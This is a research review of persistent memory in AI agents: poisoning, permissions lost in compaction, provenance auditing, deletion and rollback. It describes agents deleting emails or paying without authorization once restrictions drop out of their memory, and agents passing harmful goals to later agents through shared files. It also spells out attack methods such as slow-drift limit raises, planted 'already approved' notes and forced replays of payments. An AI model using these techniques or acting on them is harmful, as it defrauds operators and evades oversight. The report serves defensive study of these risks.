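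The figure of 48 out of 49 is a poor measure of how often promotion happened, because a combination counted if it promoted a claim in just one of 350 cases. On average, the writers promoted 18% of the claims that the user had not made, kept 8% with their source intact and left out the other 74%. The promotion rate ranged from zero to 44%, and the one combination with no promotions had stored none of these claims. Low rates therefore came mostly from leaving claims out. When a writer kept a claim, it promoted it about two times in three.

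The researchers then gave agents a reworded memory with no source and asked for something that depended on it. The agents took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised it and the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's text only reduced the rate of prohibited actions to 40.5%, a much smaller effect than naming a credential's owner had in the tests on shared logins. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced the rate to 5.8%, and task success was slightly higher, at 53.9%.

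Permissions also change, and the memory writer has to keep its record of them current. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example in which an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing database lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The database can't grant permission, but the memory writer adds refreshments to the permission record, and the agent places a $6,000 order for them.

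Cerruti and colleagues had seven models write memories of such histories in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Two other models then decided on requests using only the memory, and a program checked their decisions against the exact rules. The table shows averages over the three fields.

| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
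| Free text, from the whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated session by session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated session by session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the whole history every three sessions | 4.3% | 96.0% |

A memory writer that sees the whole history can work out which permission is current. One that updates session by session sees only its previous memory and the newest session, so it can't recover anything it recorded wrongly. Rebuilding memory from the whole history restores the correct permissions, but later updates can soon introduce errors again. In one procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

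These failures came from the faulty memories, not from careless agents. When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the agents carried out the request in 99% of trials. With a correct record and nothing else changed, they did so in 1 of 390. Using a different model to make the decisions changed the overall rates by less than one percentage point.

In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a repeated mention of an old permission for a new grant. In cybersecurity, they mostly failed to save a change, so a withdrawn permission stayed in force. The histories are synthetic and the researchers refined them to include difficult cases, so the rates in the table are not estimates for a real company. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because all the methods were tested on the same histories.

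### Restrictions lost in compaction

In February 2026, an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. According to Cerruti and colleagues, compaction had dropped the owner's instruction to confirm before acting.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce this. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

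The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the restriction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the restriction in the next message cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one case, the summary also misdescribed the task itself as deleting spam.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted restrictions of this kind into 100,000-token contexts, and various compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. The test was severe because each restriction appeared only once, at the very start, often in text stitched together from unrelated conversations, and most of the summarising models were small. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived in one of the data sets. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. No method kept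 more than 28.6% of 126 real restrictions from software projects. A separate process that listed the restrictions and attached the list to the summary kept over 90% of the inserted ones, so lack of space did not explain the losses.

Stronger models also lose restrictions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

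Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its code and progress from files, so a poor summary does little harm to them, but a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. A normal performance test therefore wouldn't reveal the loss, since an agent that has forgotten a rule can still finish the job.

Shortening an agent's context is harmless if the restrictions stay in it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their limits when they had the full context or a summary that kept the restrictions, but they did in 87% of runs when the summary left the restrictions out. Keeping the whole conversation does not fully solve the problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study in which agents followed prohibitions less and less as a conversation grew, even though the prohibitions were still in the text.

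### Memories used in the wrong place

Even an accurate memory may not belong in the current task. When follow-up questions in PASB concerned a different subject from the original claim, saving the claim still raised the failure rate from 17.8% to 43.4%. The increase was smaller than for questions on the same subject, but the agent still used the saved claim.

MemForm reports a similar result for lessons from experience. DeepSeek's model learned a policy from experiences that were valid in one setting. It behaved properly on 99% of questions from that setting but only 27% of questions from outside it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% and 52%. These results are for a hard case, because the researchers arranged the experiences to make the policy's limits easy to miss.

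An agent can also disclose a private fact by using it in the wrong context. If it remembers a user's illness from a chat about doctors' appointments, it might mention the illness in a letter to the user's employer, even when the separation between users works correctly. PASB does not measure this, because its judge assessed how a claim influenced the answers, not who would read them. Two other benchmarks come closer. PersistBench (Pulipaka et al.), which supplied half of PASB's items, tests whether memories leak from one subject into another, and CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al.) tests whether an assistant uses remembered facts only where they are appropriate.

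### Errors that pass to later agents

Agents often learn from scores that a person or another model gave their earlier work. If the scoring is biased, the bias can enter the store with the experience. For example, a grader that prefers long reports might mark padded ones as successes. A new agent that retrieves them as good examples would then write padded reports too, even though that grader never scored its work.

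*Memory Contagion* (2026) found that a grader's bias reaches later agents mainly through the content of stored records, not through how the system retrieves them. Better search would therefore not remove the bias. The effect did not appear in every system.

An agent's own actions can mislead it in the same way. Cerruti and colleagues let the memory writer read a one-line log of each decision the agent had made. The writer treated the log as evidence about permissions and created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the log contained neutral text. This feedback mainly made the agent too restrictive. After three rounds, the share of legitimate requests it carried out was 14 points lower than in the comparison, while the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

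In some safety tests, agents have also left goals in stored state for later agents to pursue.

### What memory adds

Turning memory off would prevent most of these failures, but it would also keep the agent from doing much of its work. Zhan and colleagues designed tasks in which the agent needed a detail that the user had given earlier. Without memory, the models took no prohibited actions but completed none of the legitimate tasks. The researchers also tested a whole system that wrote its own memories. Labels that the system assigned automatically reduced prohibited actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140.

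Memory can also make an agent safer by carrying restrictions into sessions that would otherwise lack them. In the permissions study, the two models that made the decisions refused every unauthorised request and accepted every legitimate one when they had a correct memory. This was a condition for including them, so the result shows what is possible with an accurate record, not how a typical model behaves.

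The performance benefits are harder to quantify from these studies. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that stored experience lets an agent adapt without retraining, and that people and agents can read and edit it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a memory writer that is too cautious loses experience that would have helped later. Restricting what the writer stores can therefore make an agent less effective even when it makes the agent safer.

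Compaction makes very long tasks possible, often with little loss in performance. In tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

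Memory is most clearly worse than no memory when its information is out of date. Ding and colleagues note that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, but accuracy held up when the system withdrew entries that new facts contradicted.

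None of these experiments measures the net effect of memory on people doing ordinary work, but they do suggest which kinds of memory are worth the risk. If an agent wrongly remembers that Maria prefers email, she gets an unwanted message and can correct the mistake. But if it misremembers who may approve a refund, an agent that follows its memory faithfully will pay a refund that the wrong person approved.

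## Can accumulated state be audited?

In June, the manufacturer's finance manager learns that the packaging supplier has received no payment since December. To explain this, she has to find out what the agent that made the payments has in its memory, where each record came from, which record led the agent to use the wrong account, and who or what has changed that record since.

Lin and colleagues define a test for whether a record's origins can be traced. An authorised auditor must be able to look up the history of any version of a record, and that history must name every original write and every earlier version that the record depends on. An evaluator checks this by comparing the history with a full trace from a controlled test. A company investigating a live agent usually has no such trace, so it may not notice if the history omits a write or an earlier version.

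### Lost wording and broken links

If the finance manager searched the store for the words of the January email, she would probably find nothing, because the memory writer rephrased the claim as a short note. In this case she can search for the false account number instead, but a planted preference such as "this supplier's invoices do not need a purchase order" contains nothing as distinctive. Asking the agent is also unreliable, since the agent in *ZoneClaw* named the wrong file as the source of its planted rule.

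Consolidation widens the search for a statement's source. Suppose the service merges notes five at a time into summaries, then merges the summaries the same way. After three rounds, a single sentence may draw on 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 original notes. If the service kept the links back to the notes, an auditor can read those notes. Otherwise, the source could be any session since the agent began work.

Reading the notes one by one may not show whether the memory is safe. Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* that checks made when records are saved let through records that look harmless and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or meets a trigger. For example, one note might say that a supplier's old account is closing, and another that the agent should use the newest account on file.

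Lin and colleagues cite a study that traced false answers to the documents that caused them, but the study's document collection did not change. An agent's store may change after every session, so the record behind the June payment may no longer exist in the form the agent read.

### A live test of provenance

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the source of the earlier figures on leaks between agents, also tested whether an auditor could trace records in MemClaw, a running service that stores shared memory for groups of agents. The researchers built both MemClaw and ArgusFleet, the program that tested it in May 2026.

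ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four records, each imitating the handling of a technical fault: an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check that the remedy worked. It fetched the last record of each chain and followed the links back. It recovered all 50 chains and identified the right writer at every step, taking a median of 0.29 seconds per record. With only 50 chains, the true success rate could be as low as 93%.

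This is good evidence that MemClaw preserves links, but ArgusFleet itself put the earlier record's identifier into each new one. The test did not require a memory writer to track sources while rewriting or merging records, which is the step that fails in the manufacturer's case. ArgusFleet also got complete chains only after slowing the test to fit MemClaw's limit of ten writes per second per tenant. In earlier, faster runs, MemClaw rejected some writes, which cut off the rest of the chain. A busy agent that does not retry rejected writes could leave similar gaps.

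MemClaw's record of who wrote a memory may also change. The test identified the writer from a field that holds an agent's identifier. An agent with enough privileges can move a memory to another agent, which replaces the identifier in that field. Unless MemClaw also stores the original writer elsewhere, an auditor would then mistake the new owner for the author.

ArgusFleet sent MemClaw 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different locations for the same system. MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 writes as near-duplicates, partly because the test's wording varied little. An attempt to correct a false record might therefore fail, and an auditor who looked only at the store would see no sign of it. In all 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated. The researchers at first reported that MemClaw detected no contradictions, because they had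 looked for the mark in the service's immediate reply and MemClaw adds it some seconds later.

In the leak tests, the researchers gave one agent its own credential, with too little privilege to read other groups' memories, but it could still fetch another group's record by its identifier. MemClaw had identified the agent, but the code for this request checked only the tenant. The operators fixed the fault the next day, and in a repeat test all 36 requests that should have failed did fail. The researchers can replay the logs of the repaired service, but their evidence for the original fault is a dated observation and their reading of the code. Anyone who investigates a hosted service may face the same difficulty, because customers usually cannot run an earlier version.

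All these tests used a single tenant, so they say nothing about isolation between MemClaw's customers.

### From a record to an action

Suppose an email in January plants a false account number in an agent's memory, and the agent uses that number to pay a genuine invoice in June. The January session contains the suspicious email but not the payment, while the June session contains the invoice and an account number from memory. A reviewer who examines each session alone never sees the email and the payment together. If the agent runs 50 sessions a day, about 7,500 sessions separate them.

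To connect an agent's action to a stored memory, an auditor must know what the agent retrieved. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines whether a log of tool calls is enough to show this. If the agent searches its memory with a tool, the log records each search, so the log of an attack that steals data must show a search before the data leaves. If the harness inserts memories automatically, the log shows only what the agent did afterwards. A monitor might still notice an unusual action, and the harness can make its own retrievals visible by logging them as separate events.

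MPBench includes two agent programs, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES loads memories automatically, so an auditor would learn less from its tool calls than from OpenClaw's. HERMES was also easier to poison.

Even a complete list of retrieved records does not show which one caused the payment. An auditor can rerun the June session with one record removed and see whether the agent still pays the wrong account. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for detecting harmful memories while an agent is running, notes that testing K retrieved memories this way takes K replays, each with newly generated actions and evaluations. With 20 memories, and ten runs of each version to allow for the model's randomness, the auditor needs 200 replays, plus ten with nothing removed. The replays also need the same model and memory that the agent used in June, and simulated tools so that they do not send more money.

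Removing one record at a time can also give the wrong answer. By June, the store may hold both January's note and several records of payments to the false account. If the auditor removes only the note, the payment records still point the agent to that account. If the auditor removes only a payment record, the note still does. Each record therefore looks harmless when tested alone. Testing every pair among 20 memories takes 190 tests instead of 20, and still misses cases with three records that each point to the false account.

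*MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of causal test with a search for structural anomalies in the store to find poisoned records after the fact. The structural search could help narrow the list of suspect records before the compute-intensive replays begin.

### Attacks that pass step-by-step checks

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents that keep memory, to study how long such attacks can go unnoticed. The attacks were of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could escape checks limited to individual steps until their effects appeared later, according to *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers in Homeland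 Security Newswire.

The article compares the agent to an employee who keeps a notebook. Someone adds the line "Requests from this person have already been approved". The line has no effect until that person makes a request, so a check of any earlier day's work would find nothing wrong.

Slow drift can also get past this check. Suppose the manufacturer's agent keeps a note of the largest payment it may make without approval, and the check rejects any change of more than 10%. An attacker could raise a £1,000 limit by 5% in each of twelve sessions, to about £1,800, without failing the check. Comparing the note with its original version would expose the increase, if someone had kept that version.

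The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) that the study appeared in IEEE Access. The site notes that the researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the results do not show how common they are. It concludes that testers should follow the whole sequence of stored records, answers and later tool calls. A test that stops as soon as it finds suspicious content cannot show whether that content would have taken effect later.

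### A different system for each customer

Developers usually test an agent before release, with an empty memory or one they prepared. In use, the agent's behaviour also depends on the records it retrieves. Two customers' agents can therefore behave differently even if they use the same model, instructions and tools, and the developer has tested neither agent with its accumulated memory.

There are too many possible stores to test them all. Ten sessions can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Most of these differences will not matter, but *MemForm* showed that order alone can change an agent's behaviour. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues found that planted text lost much of its effect when the memory already held fifty ordinary conversations, so a test with an empty store can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is in use.

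A company can partly audit its agent's accumulated memory by testing a copy of it. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the history and the task fixed, changing one thing, such as withdrawing a permission, and tracing the effect on what the agent retrieves and does. A company could do this with its own agent's memory, but a provider would need permission to use its customers' memories. In either case, the result applies only to the memory as it was when it was copied.

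### State that nobody can read as text

All the methods so far assume that an auditor can read the stored records, but some APIs return part of an agent's state in encrypted form. Since 2025, OpenAI's Responses API has been able to return a model's reasoning as an encrypted item, which the application saves and sends back with the next request. The API's compaction function can also replace earlier conversation with an encrypted item. Only the provider can decrypt these items. This lets a customer continue a task without leaving its content on the provider's servers, and lets the provider keep the model's raw reasoning private.

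Encryption makes a lost restriction much harder to find. *Lost in Context Compaction* used readable summaries, so it could count how many had dropped the rule against deleting emails. A customer with an encrypted item can only question the agent or watch what it does. If a hosted runtime compacts long sessions in the same way, its customers will have the same problem even when the full transcript is available, because the transcript does not show which parts were still in the model's context.

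Some research systems store memory as numbers rather than sentences. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which shares authors with their survey. Each update changes a recurrent matrix, a grid of numbers that the model carries forward, while its learned parameters stay the same. No entry in the grid corresponds to the supplier's bank account. To correct a false account number, an auditor would need evidence that particular updates led the model to recall it later. The auditor could get this evidence by saving the matrix before and after each session and asking the model the same question with each copy, though this would test the model's behaviour rather than inspect its memory directly.

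Cached computation poses a subtler problem, because an auditor may have the right text and still mispredict the model's decision. An ordinary prompt cache avoids this by reusing a passage's computation only when the text before it is identical. Other systems reuse it even when the preceding text differs. KVUse, for example, stores the computed state of a user's profile and reuses it after different openings.

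In R2ECAP, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) studied a system that caches a model's reasoning. Lin and colleagues report that the model could decide differently when it reused the cached state than when it recomputed the state from the same visible text. The cached numbers still carried information from the context in which the system had created them. Suppose the agent reasoned about the supplier while the false email was in view, and the service kept that computation but not the email. An auditor could read the remaining reasoning, find nothing wrong, run it through the model again and see a correct payment. Lin and colleagues conclude that an audit of reused state should identify the inputs that produced it and the model that reads it.

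Compressing cached numbers can also change a model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which storing the numbers at lower precision altered when a model refused requests but hardly changed a standard measure of its ability to predict text. For services that keep compressed state between sessions, they suggest comparing the agent's behaviour after reloading with that of a full-precision copy. None of these results on matrices and cached state comes from the hosted runtimes described at the start of this report.

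Readable state can also be stored outside the place an auditor examines. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through system prompts. Some agents recorded the goals for later agents. When the researchers disabled the memory feature, some passed the goals on through shared files, which an audit of the memory store alone would have missed.

### Scoring what a service can show

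Standard memory benchmarks would not reveal most of these gaps, because they test whether the agent recalls the right fact. An agent that gives the supplier's correct account number passes, even if nobody can find out where the number came from. Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (pilot version AOEP-v0) to score the stored state instead of the answer.

The protocol feeds a memory system a stream of events, then takes a snapshot of what the system holds. For example, a user might grant a permission, withdraw it and ask for a related record to be deleted. Fixed rules determine whether the snapshot contains the required information and whether the required changes took place. Since the rules do not rely on a model's judgement, the same snapshot always gets the same score.

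In this pilot, Ding and colleagues found the missing fields in current memory tools mentioned earlier. But a missing field does not prove that a system handles permissions badly, since the system may enforce a rule without reporting it. A field that is present may also be wrong, for example if the memory writer attributed the email's claim to the finance manager. Ding and colleagues describe the result as a pilot and list running the protocol on real systems as an open problem.

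### What a customer could reconstruct

Among the hosted services, AWS described the broadest logging for AgentCore in its 2025 preview. Developers can see an agent's reasoning, inputs, outputs and tool use at each step. The service tracks memory operations, and the gateway to outside tools records authentication events and calls. The browser tool keeps a replayable history of what agents and people did in it. Customers can view performance figures in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and can send the data to other companies' monitoring tools in OpenTelemetry, a common format. AgentCore may log more now.

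Anthropic's managed agents record memory writes as tool calls and keep a version of every change. The table applies both descriptions to the manufacturer's June payment.

| What the finance manager needs | AgentCore, as described in 2025 | Claude Managed Agents, as described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The payment and the account number used | Step traces with tool use | Tool calls in the session's event stream |
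| The memories in view at the time | Inputs to each step, and tracked memory operations | The transcript, where the agent opened the memory during the session |
| Earlier versions of the record | Not described | An immutable version for each change |
| The email behind the record | The January trace, if the company kept it and can tell which session to open | The session that made the write, if the company has not deleted it |
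| Proof that the record caused the payment | Replays by the customer | Replays by the customer |

With Claude Managed Agents, the finance manager could probably reconstruct the case if the agent itself saved the note. She would find the account number in the June transcript, open the memory that contains it, go back to that memory's first version, and look for the January session that created it, which should contain the email. If dreaming had since merged the note with others, she would also need to know which sessions and memories the process used.

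AgentCore's step traces may show the email and the payment clearly, but connecting them depends on whether the extracted record identifies the conversation it came from, which AWS's description does not specify. If it doesn't, she could search the old traces for the account number, but this works only because an account number is easy to search for.

The account number also makes the cause easier to establish. The supplier file held a different number, so if the false one appears in a retrieved memory and nowhere else in the June session, there are few other explanations. If a planted preference had instead led the agent to choose an expensive supplier, other memories and ordinary reasoning could also have contributed, and only replays would help to separate their effects.

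The provider and the company that runs the agent can see these records. The supplier cannot, and neither can a customer like Maria, who knows only what the agent told her. The company also has reason to limit access among its own staff, because the traces contain other people's conversations. Each copy sent to an outside monitoring tool adds another place where those conversations could leak.

The finance manager is also relying on the provider's records to judge what happened on the provider's system. Resolving a dispute over whether the agent or the service was at fault would require evidence from elsewhere. The bank has the dates and account numbers of the payments, and the company's mail server may still have the January email with its full sender details, which a memory record is unlikely to preserve.

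## Can bad or unwanted state be deleted or rolled back?

The finance manager now knows that a note saved in January caused six payments of £4,000 to go to the wrong account. She finds the note in the memory store and deletes it. That same week, Maria closes her account with the software company and asks it to erase everything it holds about her.

The finance manager needs the agent to stop using the false record, but she should keep a copy where the agent can't read it, because the bank or the police may ask for it. Maria's request, however, also covers copies that no agent will read again.

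### What deleting one entry leaves behind

By June, the January note has probably left traces in several places.

| Where a copy may remain | What it holds | How it could matter again |
|---|---|---|
| January's transcript | The email itself | A process that reviews old sessions extracts the claim a second time |
| A consolidated summary | The account number, reworded as a rule | A later session retrieves the summary |
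| Records of later payments | The account number, as past practice | The agent treats them as precedent |
| The vector index | An embedding of the note, sometimes with its text | A search still matches it |
| A learned skill | A payment procedure built on the note | The agent loads it for the next invoice |
| A compaction summary or cached computation | The note as an open session read it | That session carries on with it |
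| Version history and backups | The original wording | Someone restores an old version |
| Logs and traces | Whatever the agent read and wrote | Staff or outside monitoring tools can still read it |

Some memory systems don't actually delete records. They "forget" by ranking old records lower in searches, and Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still retrieve them.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often deleted information survives in summaries. They hid random codes in chat histories, had a model store the key facts in summaries, and then deleted codes in 50 of the histories. Questioning recovered a code from the summaries in about 21% of cases, whether the researchers had deleted nothing or only the original text. The rate was not higher because most summaries had left out the code from the start.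 Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, discarding them, or replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced recovery to zero. However, reworded facts are harder to find and remove than random codes.

A correct answer after deletion could also be a lucky guess. To rule this out, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same agent. One learned a secret, wrote a summary and then had the source record deleted, while the other went through the same steps without seeing the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from the first version about two thirds of the time and never from the second. The summary was just the old records joined together, so the secret was easy to recover in this test.

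The result was nearly the same in a harder case, where only the secret's three parts remained, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small open models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted source stopped all recovery in the settings tested, but the benchmark had a perfect record of which summaries those were.

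The scoring was also flawed. The prompt told the model to put its answer in one field, but the scoring program checked another, so a model could reveal the secret and still be counted as having forgotten it. An auditor therefore needs to read the raw replies before reporting zero leaks.

### Secrets that other records imply

Deleting every copy of a fact may not be enough, because ordinary records can together imply it even if none of them states it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets in long simulated conversations, each with its own trail of related records. In one kind of trail, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. Together they reveal a connection that the user asked the assistant to forget.

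They define forgetting as a condition on X, the set of messages deleted. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each S be a smallest combination of other messages that implies it. Then X forgets the secret only if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

The deletion must include every open statement of the secret and at least one message from every combination that reveals it. Each secret had about 16 such combinations, but deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average, and no secret required more than five.

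The researchers tested recovery in two ways: they asked the assistant, which used its normal search, and they gave the same model all the surviving evidence. In a system that stores single messages, deleting only the explicit statements of the secret reduced recovery through normal search from over 90% of cases to between 57% and 60%. When given all the surviving evidence, the model still inferred the secret in 96% to 99% of cases. In a system that retrieves whole sessions, normal search recovered the secret in only 17% to 29% of cases, but the model inferred it from all the surviving evidence just as often as in the first system.

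A language model then chose ten more messages to delete from twenty candidates. Across five memory designs, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, although ten deletions could have removed all the evidence for any one of them. The candidates came from a search for messages similar to the request, which missed much of that evidence.

These rates are probably higher than for a typical personal fact, since Zhang and colleagues built the trails to be redundant and tested with multiple-choice questions that let the model decline to answer. The gap between the two tests is the more general result. An assistant that says it doesn't know may only have searched poorly.

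Lin and colleagues turn this into a standard they call verified forgetting. For every item X that the service claims to have deleted, it must show that

Pr(a test question exposes X) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit chosen before the test. If 300 independent questions expose nothing, the evidence supports a limit of about 1%, but only for questions of that kind put through that interface. The tester must also show that the same questions worked before the deletion. Otherwise a system that never stored the fact would pass.

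### Skills that descend from bad skills

Removing a harmful skill is harder than removing a fact, because later skills may be derived from it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, let an agent collect skills over five rounds of computer tasks. Every new skill went straight into use. The pass rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179.

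The researchers identified eight skills as the sources of harm and tried two repairs. The full drop was 12.3 points, by their unrounded figures.

| Repair | Points recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the eight source skills | 1.7 | 10.6 |
| Remove them and every skill descended from them | 6.7 | 5.6 |

One harmful skill, for resolving conflicts in the version-control program git, had led to two more, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the first skill, the other two stayed in use, and the agent still failed four of seven git tasks in a separate test.

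The experiment used only 50 tasks with three attempts each, so a difference of 1.7 points amounts to two or three attempts, and the uncertainty around each pass rate spans about 30 points. The ordering of the repairs is plausible because it follows from how the skills were created, but the exact shares could easily differ in another run. Real skill libraries don't usually record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one, so the more thorough repair usually wouldn't be possible outside the experiment.

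Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong, and argue for checking skills before an agent uses them. The skills are text, so anyone who had saved the set from the third round could load it again and should get back to roughly 62%. The experiment shows only that removing known bad skills doesn't restore the earlier state. The remaining 5.6-point gap could come from bad skills outside the eight families, or from skills that are harmless alone but conflict when used together.

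### Snapshots, versions and selective removal

| Method | What it restores | What it loses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The whole store as it was on a given date | Everything learned since, good or bad |
| Version history | One record's earlier text | Other records that drew on the bad version |
| Removal by lineage | A store without the record and its descendants | Good content with the same ancestor, and copies with no recorded link |
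| Replay | A store rebuilt from the history without the bad input | Time and computation, and the rebuilt memories may differ from the old ones |

If the finance manager restores a snapshot from 31 December, the false preference disappears along with everything derived from it, even if no one knows where those records are. The agent also loses everything correct it has learned since then, such as another supplier's new delivery address. She has to know when the false preference first appeared, because a snapshot from February would bring it back.

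Version history, like that kept by Anthropic's managed agents, is more precise, but it works on one record at a time. Restoring the supplier note's previous text would leave the payment records and any summary unchanged.

Removal by lineage avoids both problems if the links are complete, but it can destroy many memories. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which encrypts derived memories so that deleting a source makes all its recorded descendants unreadable. It treats every message in the memory writer's input as a source, because nobody can be sure which ones influenced the result. When the writer summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of messages made 73% of the derived memories unreadable, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the writer processed only four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8% and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A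 service that expects deletion requests therefore has reason to write memories from small pieces of text from the start.

Replay restarts from a clean point and reruns the later history without the bad input. One such method, also described by Lin and colleagues, works only if the runtime can reproduce its random choices. Another recomputes only the steps that depended on a faulty memory. It made recovery faster and used fewer resources, but some of the faults came back later.

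### Actions that have already happened

None of these methods recovers the £24,000. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback, though their count of 27 works combines them. Internal rollback reverts a stored fact, workflow rollback undoes a half-finished task, and external rollback deals with effects outside the system, such as a payment or a sent email. External rollback is the rarest and matters most. Software can at best compensate for these effects, for example by asking the bank to recall the money or by writing to the people who received the email, and success depends on the bank or the recipients.

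Restoring an agent can make matters worse by repeating its actions. If an agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment, the harness restores the last checkpoint, in which the invoice is unpaid, and the agent pays again. Payment systems usually prevent this by using a unique reference to recognize repeated requests. But a language model may write the request slightly differently the second time, so the payment system treats it as new. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this with code commits, using Claude Code with another company's model, Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore produced duplicate commits, and none of the ten runs without checkpoints did.

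To prevent a restored agent from repeating an action such as a payment, the harness can keep a record of completed actions that a restore doesn't rewind. When the agent reaches the payment again, the harness returns the saved result instead of sending the request. *ACRFence* applies the same rule to credentials, so a single-use credential can't be used again after a restore.

### When the restore itself does harm

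An attacker can trigger these duplicates. In one scenario from *ACRFence*, a payee controls a service that the agent uses to verify invoices. The payee makes that service crash the agent just after each payment, so the agent pays the invoice again every time it is restored. In another, an employee obtains a genuine approval, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval arrived, and has the agent use it for something else.

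Restoring only part of the state creates a different security risk. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack on HERMES, which saves snapshots of a project's files before changing them but may keep its own security judgements elsewhere. The project contains malicious code when HERMES takes the snapshot. The agent removes the code, checks the result and records that the project is clean. If the user then rolls the files back, the malicious code returns but the record that the project is clean remains, so the agent can release the project without checking it again. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the snapshot and the judgement were both accurate when the agent made them.

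Restores can also undo a legitimate deletion. Suppose the software company erases Maria's records in June and a failed update in July forces it to load a backup from May. Her records come back with it, and so do any permissions that the company has withdrawn since. Lin and colleagues write the requirement as

L(rollback(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))

where L is the part of the memory that the agent uses, t_0 is the date of the backup and P_t applies all the deletions and access rules in force today. Restoring the old state is only half the job, because the service must then repeat every erasure made since.

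To keep erased data from being stored again, a service needs a list of what it erased, and that list must not contain another copy of the data. Record numbers would be enough for whole records. For erased text, Saleh and colleagues used a keyed fingerprint, a code computed with a secret key that doesn't reveal the original text. Their filter blocks any new record with exactly the same content, but it misses a record that differs by one capital letter.

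The same conflict is more severe with immutable logs, which help auditors but hold content that can't be erased on request. A common compromise is to keep personal content outside the log and record only a reference to it, so that the content can be deleted while the history of events remains.

### What hosted services keep, and for how long

How much state a customer can delete or roll back depends on what the provider stores. OpenAI's API documentation in 2025 listed different retention periods for different kinds of data.

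| What OpenAI's API stored in 2025 | Default period | Under Zero Data Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | Customer content left out |
| Individual responses | 30 days, unless the developer turned storage off | Not stored |
| Conversation objects, which carry state between requests | Until the customer deleted them | Not eligible |
| Files and vector stores | Until the customer deleted them | Not eligible |

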